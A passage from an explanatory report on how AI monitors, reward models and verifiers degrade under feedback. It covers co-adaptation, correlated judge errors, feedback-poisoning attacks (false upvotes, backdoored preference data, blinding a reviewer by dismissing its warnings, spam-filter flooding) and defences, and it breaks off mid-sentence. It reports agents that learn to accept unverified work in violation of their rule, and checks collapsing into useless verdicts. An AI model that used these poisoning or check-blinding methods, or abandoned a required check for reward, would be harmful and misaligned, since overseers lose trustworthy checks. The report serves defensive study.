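Freezing a judge protects it from changes in shared weights, but it can still go out of date. Chen and Pan had the frozen judge and the three outside models rank the generator's current pictures, then measured how well the rankings agreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, agreement fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. By the end, a high score from the frozen judge barely predicted whether the outside models would also rate the picture highly.

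Chen and Pan tried to keep the judge current over five training rounds of 2,000 steps each. Between rounds, they updated it on the generator's latest pictures, using labels from the judge itself, and froze it again. Agreement recovered after each update and then decayed within the round. The peaks also fell, from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth.

The new pictures were the right ones to train on, but the labels repeated the judge's existing mistakes. A team would have the same problem if it retrained a monitor on the monitor's own past verdicts, or on the decisions of humans who mostly follow the monitor, like the radiologists who deferred to a simulated AI product. Updating can be worthwhile when the labels come from elsewhere. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) found this in *Cooper*, where they kept updating a reward model for mathematics with examples that an answer-checking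 program had confirmed.

Chen and Pan's repair combines a locked judge with a small number of outside scores. The judge follows the generator's weights for the first 250 steps, so that it adapts to the early changes, and then stays fixed. From then on, the three outside models score about one picture in 16. Locking alone removed 89% of the extra damage from shared weights, but GenEval still fell from 49.5 to 44.9 because the generator could exploit the locked judge. With the outside scores added, GenEval rose to 54.4 in a simple version of the repair and 60.2 in the full version.

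The full version chooses which pictures to send out for scoring by comparing the locked judge with a second judge, which keeps changing with the generator but no longer sets the rewards. It sends out the pictures that the changing judge scores much higher than the locked one, because those are where the changing judge's standard seems to have slipped. It also uses the outside scores to correct its estimates for the other pictures, and has the locked judge score noisier versions of each picture. Scoring the noisier versions accounts for a good part of the improvement from 49.5 to 60.2, so outside evidence doesn't explain all of it.

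More outside scoring did not always help. When the same three models scored every picture without the internal judge, GenEval reached only 51.5, although the outside models' own scores rose more than in any other version Chen and Pan report. The generator had probably begun to exploit them too. The outside models are also fixed judges with blind spots, and they are most useful as a reference when the generator isn't constantly training on them. Human audit labels likewise stop being an independent measure of the result once a developer puts them into the reward.

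The repair also worked on a second, stronger image generator with a different design. But both experiments used automatic outside scorers and public benchmarks, so they don't establish a ratio of one in 16 as a rule for monitoring coding agents.

### When true labels still reward the wrong thing

Accurate labels for the check don't always prevent co-adaptation. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve programming problems and to compare pairs of its own solutions. The verifier's reward was based on test cases that determined which solutions were correct, but the researchers still had to guard against two kinds of collapse.

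In the "safe bet collapse", the verifier gives every solution a middling score. Suppose a correct solution counts as 1, an incorrect one as 0, and the verifier's reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the true value. A score of 0.5 then always earns half the maximum reward. A verifier that can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones would earn the same on average by guessing 0 or 1, so it gains nothing by giving a more decisive score. Singh and colleagues changed the reward so that a score earns something only if it is within 0.2 of the true value, which means a score of 0.5 earns nothing.

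The "empty solution loop" is closer to what could go wrong in deployment. If the verifier trains on pairs in which both solutions are wrong, the model can start producing empty or obviously broken programs. The verifier is rewarded for classifying these as wrong, which is easy, so its accuracy would look excellent even though the programs were worthless. Singh and colleagues prevented this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution.

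A company could create a mild version of this loop by rewarding a coding agent and its reviewer together for the number of bugs the reviewer correctly finds. The easiest way to raise that number would be for the agent to write obvious bugs. The reviewer's precision and recall could both improve because the bugs had become easier to find.

With the two safeguards, joint training improved both the solutions and the verifier. On three programming benchmarks, the share of problems solved on the first attempt was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. Singh and colleagues don't report how often the collapses occurred without the safeguards, so their work is better evidence that the collapses can happen than of how likely they are.

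### Agents that learn to accept each other's work

Accurate feedback can also make a check lenient. Shi and colleagues showed this with a repeated peer-review game, which Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *PROVE*. Two AI agents work together for ten episodes. In each one, both do a task, such as analysing code or extracting records, and then accept or reject each other's work. The rule is to accept work only after receiving the complete log of how it was done.

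The logs are usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the agents can send each other only about 1,000 characters. The complete log therefore never arrives, so the only verdict allowed under the rule is "reject". After each episode, the agents find out whether their verdicts matched the truth. They earn 10 points for each match and write private notes that they can read in later episodes.

Most of the work is correct, so an agent that follows the rule and rejects work without the log keeps getting feedback that it was wrong. After a few episodes, it typically writes a note saying that a missing log shouldn't lead to automatic rejection. It then accepts the work and gets feedback that it was right. Across ten models, agents began accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of the games. Shi and colleagues call this collusion, although it requires no agreement between the agents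 and no intent to deceive.

Let *p* be the probability that the other agent's work is correct. Without the log, accepting scores 10*p* points on average and rejecting scores 10(1 − *p*), so accepting scores higher whenever *p* is above 1/2. In Luo and colleagues' runs, *p* was about 0.87, which gives 8.7 points for accepting and 1.3 for rejecting.

An agent that accepts everything is right 87% of the time, but as a check it is useless, with a recall of zero.

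A larger penalty for accepting bad work could restore the incentive to reject, but it would have to be very large. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting work that is wrong. On average, accepting without the log earns

*p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)

and rejecting earns (1 − *p*) − *p*. Accepting pays better if 2*p* is greater than (1 − *p*)(2 + λ). To make rejecting the better choice, the penalty therefore has to exceed

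λ = (4*p* − 2) / (1 − *p*)

This is about 11 when the generator's work is right 87% of the time (*p* = 0.87), 36 at 95%, and 196 at 99%. Keeping a check honest by penalizing its mistakes therefore gets harder as the generator improves. A developer would also have to know *p*, which differs between tasks and changes during training.

The incentive doesn't fully explain how the models behaved. On ten of the task sequences, Gemma 4 31B got 86% of its tasks right, and both agents accepted without the log in 14% of episodes. Gemini 3.7 Flash got 83.5% right, but both agents accepted without the log in 85% of episodes. Models evidently differ in how readily such feedback overrides a rule.

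### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues removed the dependence on *p* by making the reward for a verdict depend on the evidence behind it. If the complete log has arrived, a correct verdict scores 1 and an incorrect one scores −1. If it hasn't, rejecting scores 0 and accepting scores −1, even if the work later turns out to be correct. An agent without the log therefore always scores higher by rejecting. When the log can be sent, a correct verdict based on it scores higher than a rejection without it, so the agent has a reason to ask for it.

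Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, was trained on 192 games of six episodes each, then tested on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%. The agents' success rate at their own tasks was 87.0% before training and 86.5% after, a difference well within the noise.

In games where the log could be sent, the trained agents accepted work in 92.3% of cases once the log arrived, compared with 92.0% before training, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. Over both kinds of game, they rejected 70.4% of defective work, up from 25.0%. A trained agent also mostly followed the rule when its partner was untrained. It accepted work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while the untrained partner did so in 69.0%.

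The method needs a rule that states what evidence is required, and a means of confirming it that the agents can't tamper with. Here, a program compared the messages with the log character by character. The method would suit a rule such as "Approve only after the tests pass", but not "Approve only if the design is sensible", because someone would have to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

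The leniency in Shi and colleagues' game came from notes that the agents read before the next episode, while their weights stayed the same. The game therefore doesn't show whether, or how fast, a check would become lenient if a developer retrained its weights on similar feedback. Luo and colleagues did retrain weights, but they rewarded only evidence and did not test a version that rewarded outcomes.

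The incentive carries over, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the agent learns. Suppose a code reviewer asks for a test before approving a change, and 87% of changes would have worked without one. Most of its requests will look unnecessary afterwards, and developers will dismiss many of them. Retraining the reviewer on those dismissals rewards it for asking less often.

Deployment can make the incentive stronger than it is in the game, where the agents hear about every mistake. Suppose only a share *s* of wrongly accepted changes is discovered, and the others count as correct approvals. The penalty then has to exceed 2*p* / (*s*(1 − *p*)) − 2. If *p* is 0.87 and one bad approval in ten is discovered, this threshold is about 132, compared with about 11 when all of them are.

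### What a second check adds

Developers often add a second check, hoping it will catch what the first one misses. It helps less when the two make the same mistakes, as language models often do.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge 39 others' answers to difficult exam questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

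A reviewer built on the same model as the coding agent is an extreme case of this similarity. If the agent misunderstands how a library works, the reviewer probably will too. Using a different company's model may help less than hoped, because Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Newer models seem to fit that pattern.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Each model chose correctly 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Question difficulty seems to explain little of this correlation. In a wider group of six leading models, adjusting for how difficult weaker models found each question left the correlation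 almost unchanged on this test and lowered it only slightly on another.

These figures show how much a second check is worth. Suppose each of two checks misses a share *m* of bad outputs, and their misses have correlation ρ. The share that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

If each check misses *m* = 8% of bad outputs, roughly the error rate of these models, one check misses 80 out of 1,000. If the errors were independent, a second check would catch about 74 of those 80, leaving about 6. With a correlation of 0.56, it catches only about 32, leaving about 48.

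Co-adaptation makes the correlation between the two checks' misses more important. If the generator has learned to make mainly the mistakes that the first check misses, the second check faces those mistakes instead of a typical mixture. An independent second check would still miss only 8% of them, but at a correlation of 0.56 it would miss about 60%. The real figure could be higher or lower, because training may produce unusual mistakes that the original test didn't contain.

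Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help much. A standard formula converts *n* judges with an average error correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent judges stays below 1/ρ no matter how many judges a developer adds, where ρ is their average correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine were wrong. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. People often disagree about the answers in this task, so some of these errors are debatable.

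In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 model-and-prompt combinations for labelling products was worth only about 2.6 independent votes because its members' errors were correlated, but it still outperformed each of them. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so switching to another family helped more than rewording the prompt.

A weaker model can sometimes be a more useful second check than another strong one. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open models, which were right about 66% of the time. If a check with that accuracy and correlation reviewed the same 1,000 bad outputs as the first check, about 36 would get past both, compared with 48 if the second check were a leading model. But the weaker check would also wrongly flag about a third of the good outputs, so it would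 suit a system that sends doubtful cases for closer review better than one that blocks them.

The weak models were less useful as voters. On the test where the three leading models did best, their majority was right 93.3% of the time, while a panel of six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time. On a second test, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. Developers can't tell from the models' names or makers which combination will catch more mistakes, so they need at least a small set of cases with trusted labels to find out which mistakes their checks share.

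## Poisoning through feedback channels

In feedback poisoning, attackers deliberately submit false corrections so that retraining changes a system in the way they want. Spammers report their own messages as harmless, and companies report their rivals' content as abusive. Unlike the users who taught chatbots to flatter and the reviewers who cleared dangerous commands, these attackers are trying to do damage.

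The attackers considered here have ordinary accounts. They can choose prompts, rate answers, report content and appeal against a check's decisions, but they cannot change the stored training data or choose which ratings the developer uses. This limits their attacks on a generator, because the model writes the answers they rate. Attackers often have more control over a check. A spammer writes the email that the filter judges, and can also open an account, receive the email and report it as "not spam".

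Some attackers want to change the generator, for example so that it praises a product or writes insecure code. Others want a check to miss one kind of case but otherwise work normally. Someone who plans to slip a certain flaw into a software project could first dismiss an AI reviewer's warnings about that flaw in harmless code, until the reviewer stops giving them. Few people will notice, because recall falls only on a narrow set of cases. Still other attackers want a check to raise so many false alarms that people ignore it or switch it off. Users notice the false alarms quickly, but the attacker still succeeds if they respond by disabling the check.

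### Upvoting false answers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a single user who could only write prompts and vote on answers could change a model's answers to everyone else. The study used two small open models, Zephyr-7B-beta for the main results and Qwen 2.5-7B as a cross-check.

The attacker words a request so that the model picks at random between a true statement and a chosen falsehood, then upvotes the falsehood whenever it appears. The odds should be roughly even, because the attacker can only upvote the falsehood if it appears, and an upvote teaches the model very little if it already produces the falsehood every time. Zephyr produced the false text in 68% of attempts and Qwen in 47%. GPT-5, a far stronger model, produced it in 43%, but the researchers could only test its answers, not retrain it.

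They then simulated the attacker's votes, mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones, and trained Zephyr on all 2,000. The training method, KTO, makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. Afterwards they asked the model ordinary questions, each with a true and a false answer to choose from.

| What the attacker did | False answer chosen before | False answer chosen after |
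|---|---|---|
| Voted for claims about a fictional animal | 5% | 51% |
| Did the same, with the target question added to each prompt | 5% | 65% |
| Wrote the training examples about the animal directly | 5% | 97% |
| Voted for false financial news | 34% | 81% |

Only someone with privileged access could write the examples directly, so the 97% is an upper limit for comparison. The attacks hardly changed the model's general ability. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, was 63.2% before the privileged attack, 62.9% after it, and around 60% after the voting attacks. A developer who checked only that benchmark would have released the poisoned model.

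The 51% is weak evidence that the votes taught the model a false belief, because a model with no information about the animal would also choose the false answer half the time. The votes may only have removed the model's preference for the truth. This loss of preference alone can't explain the 65% and 81%.

Answers to open questions were much harder to poison. When the researchers asked what the animal was, the models gave their original answer, even after training on up to 5,000 examples with as many as 40% poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers. It was easier to make a model write insecure code that skips the step confirming a program has connected to the genuine server. The poisoned model skipped this step in 60% of open coding tasks and chose the insecure option in 53% of two-way questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening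 something a model already tends to do is easier than overwriting what it knows. They also tried DPO, a method that trains on pairs of answers, and describe the effect as comparable, but the rates they give are much lower, at 11% on two-way questions and 5% on open ones.

All these experiments poisoned generators, and none retrained a monitor or reward model on false votes. A check may well be at least as easy to poison, because it usually chooses between two verdicts. That task is closer to the two-way questions than to the open ones, on which the attack mostly failed. This is an inference and still needs to be tested.

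### Earlier attacks on preference data

Earlier experiments gave the attacker more access, usually as a paid annotator or as someone who could add to a public dataset. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a preference dataset for the labels to flip that would best make a model's answers longer, and so more expensive. Flipping 5% of the labels raised the average answer length from 63 tokens to 86. The reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer of two answers fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, so a test of safety alone would not have revealed the attack.

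The best-known result from 2023 is partly reassuring. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful requests and then marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The annotator wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains the secret word. The backdoor has to survive the training of the reward model and then of the generator.

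The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 0.5% of the data poisoned (212 conversations), its accuracy on prompts containing the secret word fell from about 75% to 44%, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. On ordinary prompts it was as accurate as before, even with 10% of the data poisoned. The generator was much harder to corrupt, and the attacker had to poison about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 conversations, before the backdoor survived both stages. Rando and Tramèr called this "surprisingly robust" and thought a real attacker might find 5% impractical.

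Only the generator showed that robustness. The reward model, which is a check, failed at a tenth of the poisoning rate needed to make the generator fail. If a developer also used the reward model to screen outputs or rank answers after training, the second stage of training would not protect those uses.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, showed that the second stage can also amplify an attack. They added preference pairs, amounting to 1–5% of the data, that favoured replies mentioning a company or group positively or negatively. The poisoned reward models ranked the planted kind of reply above the original good one in 80–95% of comparisons on average, again with no loss of accuracy on clean data. The generator then trained for three rounds on the replies that the reward model ranked highest, and in most cases the planted mentions became more common each round. The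 attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. In several of the combinations with positive sentiment, at least 95% of the top-ranked replies mentioned the target, which any tester would notice.

On the larger of their two datasets, the added pairs made up only 1% of the preference data, well below the 5% that Rando and Tramèr's attack needed. One likely reason is that praising a soft drink doesn't conflict with safety training. The generator was also trained differently. The 2023 finding may therefore hold only for difficult goals and some training methods. *LLM Hypnosis* does not overturn it either, because KTO and DPO train the generator directly on people's votes, without a separate reward model, and so lack the stage that had resisted the attack. Hillel and colleagues added an attacker who needs neither a secret word nor a job as an annotator.

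### The number of poisoned examples and their share

Collecting millions of honest votes may not protect a large company from a few hundred false ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 planted documents the attack worked at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents were only 0.00016% of its training data. With 100 documents the attack failed.

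They found the same when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. An ordinary user cannot write training examples as these attackers did, but Hillel and colleagues saw a similar pattern with votes. One hundred poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still produced the false financial news in 73% of two-way questions.

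Rando and Tramèr had concluded instead that the share of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. They found that the attack worked less well when a model was trained twice on data with 3% poison than when it was trained once on data with 5%. But repeating examples is not the same as adding new ones, so this is weak evidence against the later results.

The fine-tuning experiment suggests how the number of poisoned examples and their share could both matter. Most of the clean data that Souly and colleagues added had nothing to do with harmful requests. However large the dataset became, it had one clean example of the model refusing a harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example, so the share of poison among the relevant examples never changed. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own result, that most honest feedback is about other things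 and does not counteract the falsehood.

How easily an attacker can poison a check probably depends more on the number of corrections about the targeted kind of case than on the total number. Suppose a company collects a million corrections a month, of which 50 concern one unusual type of payment. An attacker who submits 100 false dismissals about that type controls two thirds of the labels for those payments with only 0.01% of all corrections. Once the check stops flagging those payments, honest reviewers no longer see them and can't add enough correct labels to outnumber the false ones.

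### Spam filters

Spam filters have one of the longest records of learning from users under attack. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Apart from a correction for rare words, the score is

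*s* / (*s* + *h*)

where *s* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *h* the share of legitimate ones. The filter combines the scores of the most telling words and labels the message as spam, legitimate or unsure. An office might retrain it every week on everyone's mail.

The attacker sends messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The recipients mark them as spam, and at the next retraining the filter raises the spam scores of all those words. Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a product name appears in 2 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. The name's score is 0.17. After 101 attack messages that contain the name, its score is 0.91, and a legitimate email that mentions the product starts to look like spam to the filter.

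The flooding attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when attack messages made up 1% of the training set. At that error rate, most users would be better off without the filter. The attack needs no false corrections, because recipients are right to label the messages as spam. It was less subtle than 1% suggests, though, because the messages were very long. At 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

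A more precise version of the attack makes the filter block one particular email. A company bidding for a contract could send its customer spam containing its competitors' names and products, so that the filter learns to block a competing bid. Nelson and colleagues simulated this with 20 target emails. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in each target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the emails. Other mail would mostly arrive as usual, so the customer would have little reason to suspect the filter.

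Nelson and colleagues assumed that attack messages are always labelled "spam". They noted that an attacker who could get messages labelled as legitimate might do more damage, by getting spam into the inbox. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to shift the boundary of Gmail's spam filter by marking huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, does not say how far any of them moved the filter, so his report is better evidence that attackers try this than that it works.

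Bursztein also describes people using feedback against others. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's rating in Google's and Apple's stores, and sellers on black markets discussed how to use Google's systems against a competitor. Some attackers gave fake likes to innocent people's content, hoping that Google would punish those people for cheating. Bursztein advises developers to assume that attackers will abuse any feedback mechanism, and never to let feedback trigger a penalty without other evidence.

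### How much corruption a learner can tolerate

Theorists study a simpler version of the problem, the multi-armed bandit. A learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees a reward only for the one it chose. A news site works this way when it picks which article to show and learns from clicks. The learner mostly picks the option with the best record but occasionally tries the others, in case it has misjudged them.

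*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) adds an attacker who sees each choice and can change the reward before it reaches the learner. The attacker wants the learner to keep choosing an inferior option. If the attacker raised that option's rewards, it would have to do so every time the learner chose it. Lowering the rewards of the other options takes much less interference, because once they look bad, the learner rarely tries them and the attacker rarely has to act again.

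If the better option's average reward is higher by Δ, the attacker has to remove a little more than Δ on average each time it intervenes. Over T rounds, a good learner tries options that look inferior only about log T times, so the total reward the attacker has to remove grows roughly as Δ · log T. In a simulation with two options and 10,000 rounds, the learner chose the worse one 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it. The attacker had a reason to alter rewards only in the six rounds when the learner chose the better option. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that no attack on UCB, another popular bandit algorithm, can succeed by altering rewards much less in total than the best known attack does.

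This attacker is far more powerful than a user. Jun and colleagues let the attacker see every reward and alter it by any amount, whereas a user gives one rating among many and a thumbs-down has a fixed size. But the result does show which feedback is most valuable to corrupt. A monitor that flags a random 1% of the actions it would otherwise pass depends on the labels for those actions to reveal its misses, so an attacker who can influence those labels doesn't need to alter the rest.

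Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, designed a learner that withstands some tampering. They measure it by adding up the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in each round:

C = Σₜ maxₐ |rₜ(a) − sₜ(a)|

Here sₜ(a) is the genuine reward of option *a* in round *t*, and rₜ(a) is the reward after tampering. Standard algorithms can fail even when C is small because they rule options out after a short early trial. If the attacker tampers with the rewards in that trial, the learner may permanently discard the best option.

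The robust learner runs several copies of the basic algorithm at different speeds. It uses the slow copies only occasionally and at random, so little of the corruption reaches them. If a copy is used in one round in a thousand, and the attacker can't predict which, then 1,000 units of corruption put only about one unit into that copy. The slow copies take longer to rule out an option, but when one does, the faster copies have to drop it too.

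With K options, the learner's expected loss compared with always choosing the best one is at most about

Σ (K · C + log T) · log(KT) / Δ

where the sum runs over the inferior options and Δ is how far each falls short of the best. The bound rises in a straight line with C, and the learner doesn't need to know C in advance. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that a learner with the best possible performance on clean data can't avoid losses that grow in proportion to corruption in the worst case. A developer can get more robustness only by accepting slower learning when nobody is attacking.

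Later researchers tightened the bound, beginning with *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019). *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists extensions to other settings, including learners that compare options in pairs, as many reward models do. All this theory treats C as given, but in practice a developer can try to keep C small, and most defences against feedback poisoning are ways of doing so.

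### Limits on each account

The simplest defence is to cap how many corrections each account can contribute to training. If a rating can change a reward by at most 1, *m* fake accounts with *k* ratings each can add at most *m* · *k* to C. Bursztein recommends such caps, or weights that shrink as an account submits more, so that no small group of users or internet addresses supplies much of the training data.

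The cap on each user's corrections should be a fixed number, not a percentage of the data. With a million corrections, a 0.1% cap allows 1,000 from one person, several times as many as the experiments above needed. With a cap of five, an attacker who wants 200 false votes has to control 40 accounts.

Attackers can buy accounts to get around a cap on feedback. Bursztein says that rate limits across the industry are a major reason for the busy black markets in accounts and internet addresses. A cap therefore makes an attack cost money but doesn't rule it out. It also discards honest feedback, and the first people to reach it may be the heaviest users, such as a reviewer who spends all day on one kind of fraud and knows it especially well.

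### Weighting users by reputation

A developer can give more weight to corrections from people whose earlier corrections proved right, so new fake accounts have almost no influence. Patient attackers can still build a reputation with hundreds of honest corrections about things they don't care about, then use it to give weight to a few false ones about the case they want to affect.

If the developer weights users' corrections by how often those users agree with the check, people who notice its mistakes lose influence. Weighting by agreement with the majority likewise reduces the influence of honest minorities. For example, a filter for abusive posts might keep flagging harmless phrases from a dialect that 1% of users speak, and 300 of those users might appeal. The log would then show a burst of similar corrections from connected accounts, all against the check and against most other users'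 ratings. It would look much the same if a scammer hired 300 people to report fraudulent adverts as harmless.

Robust algorithms don't distinguish attacks from accurate but unusual feedback. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, corruption is any departure from the usual pattern of rewards, such as when building work makes a restaurant temporarily less pleasant. Customers who complain about the noise are telling the truth, but a method that discounts unusual feedback will discount their complaints along with honest mistakes and attacks.

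Someone has to read a sample of the disputed posts to tell the dialect speakers from the scammers. A developer can also base users' reputations on an independent audit, with labels from people who understand the dialect. Both take skilled labour, and the audit gives little information about users who rarely correct anything the auditors have labelled.

### Testing corrections before admitting them

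A developer can also test a correction's effect before training on it. Nelson and colleagues trained small copies of SpamBayes with and without each new message and compared their mistakes on 50 other messages. They repeated this five times per message and rejected any message that made the filter clearly worse. The method caught all the dictionary-style attack messages and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages.

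It failed against the attack on a single email. The damage would appear only when the competing bid arrived, and nothing like the bid was in the test set. The other experiments have the same gap. Poisoned reward models kept their accuracy on clean data, and Hillel and colleagues' model kept its general knowledge. A test can find a blinded check only if it contains the kind of case that the attacker chose, so a developer has to guess the likely targets, keep the test cases secret and renew them. (Tests of the whole updated check before release have the same limitation.)

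Testing each correction separately also takes a lot of computation. Ten short training runs per message are practical for a word-counting filter but not for a large language model, so developers would have to test corrections in batches. A batch of 10,000 corrections may improve the check overall and still contain 100 that stop it from detecting one kind of payment. Testing can also lead developers to discard an honest minority's corrections. If the test set contains the filter's old mistakes about the dialect, corrections that would fix those mistakes lower the score.

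Looking for suspicious examples may not reveal poisoning. Baumgärtner and colleagues considered detection ineffective because their planted replies were so similar to the originals. They suggest using different sources of data for the reward model and the generator. When they had a clean reward model rank a poisoned generator's replies, it rarely chose those with the planted content until most of the replies contained it. This defense requires a second source of feedback that the same attacker can't reach.

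### Tracing and undoing an attack

Some attacks will get through, so a developer can prepare to undo them. To do this, the developer needs to record which account sent each correction, when, and which versions of the system were trained on it. After discovering an attack, the developer removes the false corrections, returns to the last version that was not trained on them, and retrains it on the remaining corrections.

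If a written rule is linked to the false downvotes behind it, a person can easily undo the attack by deleting the rule. An attack that has changed a model's weights is harder to undo. A model that a developer updates every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, goes through 144 versions in 30 days, so undoing a month-old attack means either losing a month of honest learning or repeating it. The developer also has to decide what to do with everything that later versions influenced, such as a generator trained on the poisoned reward model's scores, or users' ratings of that generator's outputs. Continuing to train on clean data instead is unreliable. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, it weakened a planted behaviour only slowly and at a rate they could not predict.

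Traceable records also reduce users' privacy somewhat, because the company has to keep their identities attached to their ratings for as long as it might need to undo an attack. That could be a long time. Flooding produces complaints within days, but if a check stops flagging one kind of fraud, the company may not find out until the losses appear in its accounts.

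## Evidence from recommender systems, hospitals and policing

Recommender systems learn from clicks on the items they recommended. Hospital warning models learn from patients whom doctors treated because of a warning, and police forecasting software learns from crimes that officers found where the software had sent them. Each model helps create the data it is next trained on, as does a check that learns from reactions to its flags.

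| Field | How the model's output changes its next training data | Counterpart in a check on an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | People click only on items that the system shows them | Reviewers judge only the cases that the check flagged |
| Community Notes | Ratings decide which notes appear, and may also train the AI that writes them | Users' reactions retrain both generator and check |
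| Hospitals | Doctors act on a warning and prevent the outcome | The check blocks an action, so no harm follows |
| Policing | Officers record crime where the model sends them | Reviewers find problems where the check tells them to look |

### Recommender systems

Suppose a site has two equally good videos, and a tenth of the people who see either one click on it. If the recommender shows the first video to 900 people and the second to 100, the log contains 90 clicks on the first and 10 on the second. A model that learns from the number of clicks will treat the first video as nine times as popular and show it even more.

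A common correction divides each click by the probability that the system showed the item. Here that gives 90 / 0.9 and 10 / 0.1, which are both 100. An auditor makes the same correction by multiplying the misses in a 1% sample by 100. The correction can't help with items the system never shows, and it is unreliable for items it rarely shows. If the system shows a video to one person in a thousand, one accidental click counts as a thousand. Developers therefore also need to show some items at random, just as a monitor needs some random flags.

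In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated users choosing items ranked by a recommender system. The users had fixed tastes but only partly knew how much they would enjoy an item, so the rankings influenced what they chose. Training the system on those choices made users behave more alike without making them better off.

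In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) instead modelled users whose tastes change. Clicking on an item increased a user's interest in it and ignoring it reduced that interest, so interests could drift to extremes. A recommender that knew users' tastes perfectly caused the fastest drift, so better predictions did not prevent it. Continual random exploration and a growing pool of items slowed the drift.

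There are also signs of the loop in real data. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Sinha and colleagues that tried to separate people's own ratings from the recommender's influence. The influence looked stronger in datasets collected over a long period by services that had used a recommender from the start.

But audits and experiments on political videos have found smaller effects than people feared. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) compared automated accounts that copied real users' viewing with accounts that followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, and the difference was largest for very partisan viewing histories.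 When an account switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 of them.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) slanted the recommendations on a purpose-built video site. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, this had only a limited effect on political opinions. The exposure was short, so the experiments could have missed a slow change over years.

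Neither study contradicts Chaney's simulation, which measured how similar users became, not how partisan they became. Both suggest that people's own choices can outweigh the effect of the feedback loop. When recommendations are poor, people can search for something else, and their searches give the recommender new information. When a monitor lets an action through, there is usually no user to provide new information in this way, so the reassuring results apply only weakly to checks.

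### Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is a closer match. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X uses a scoring model to decide which notes everyone sees. In simplified form, it predicts each rating as

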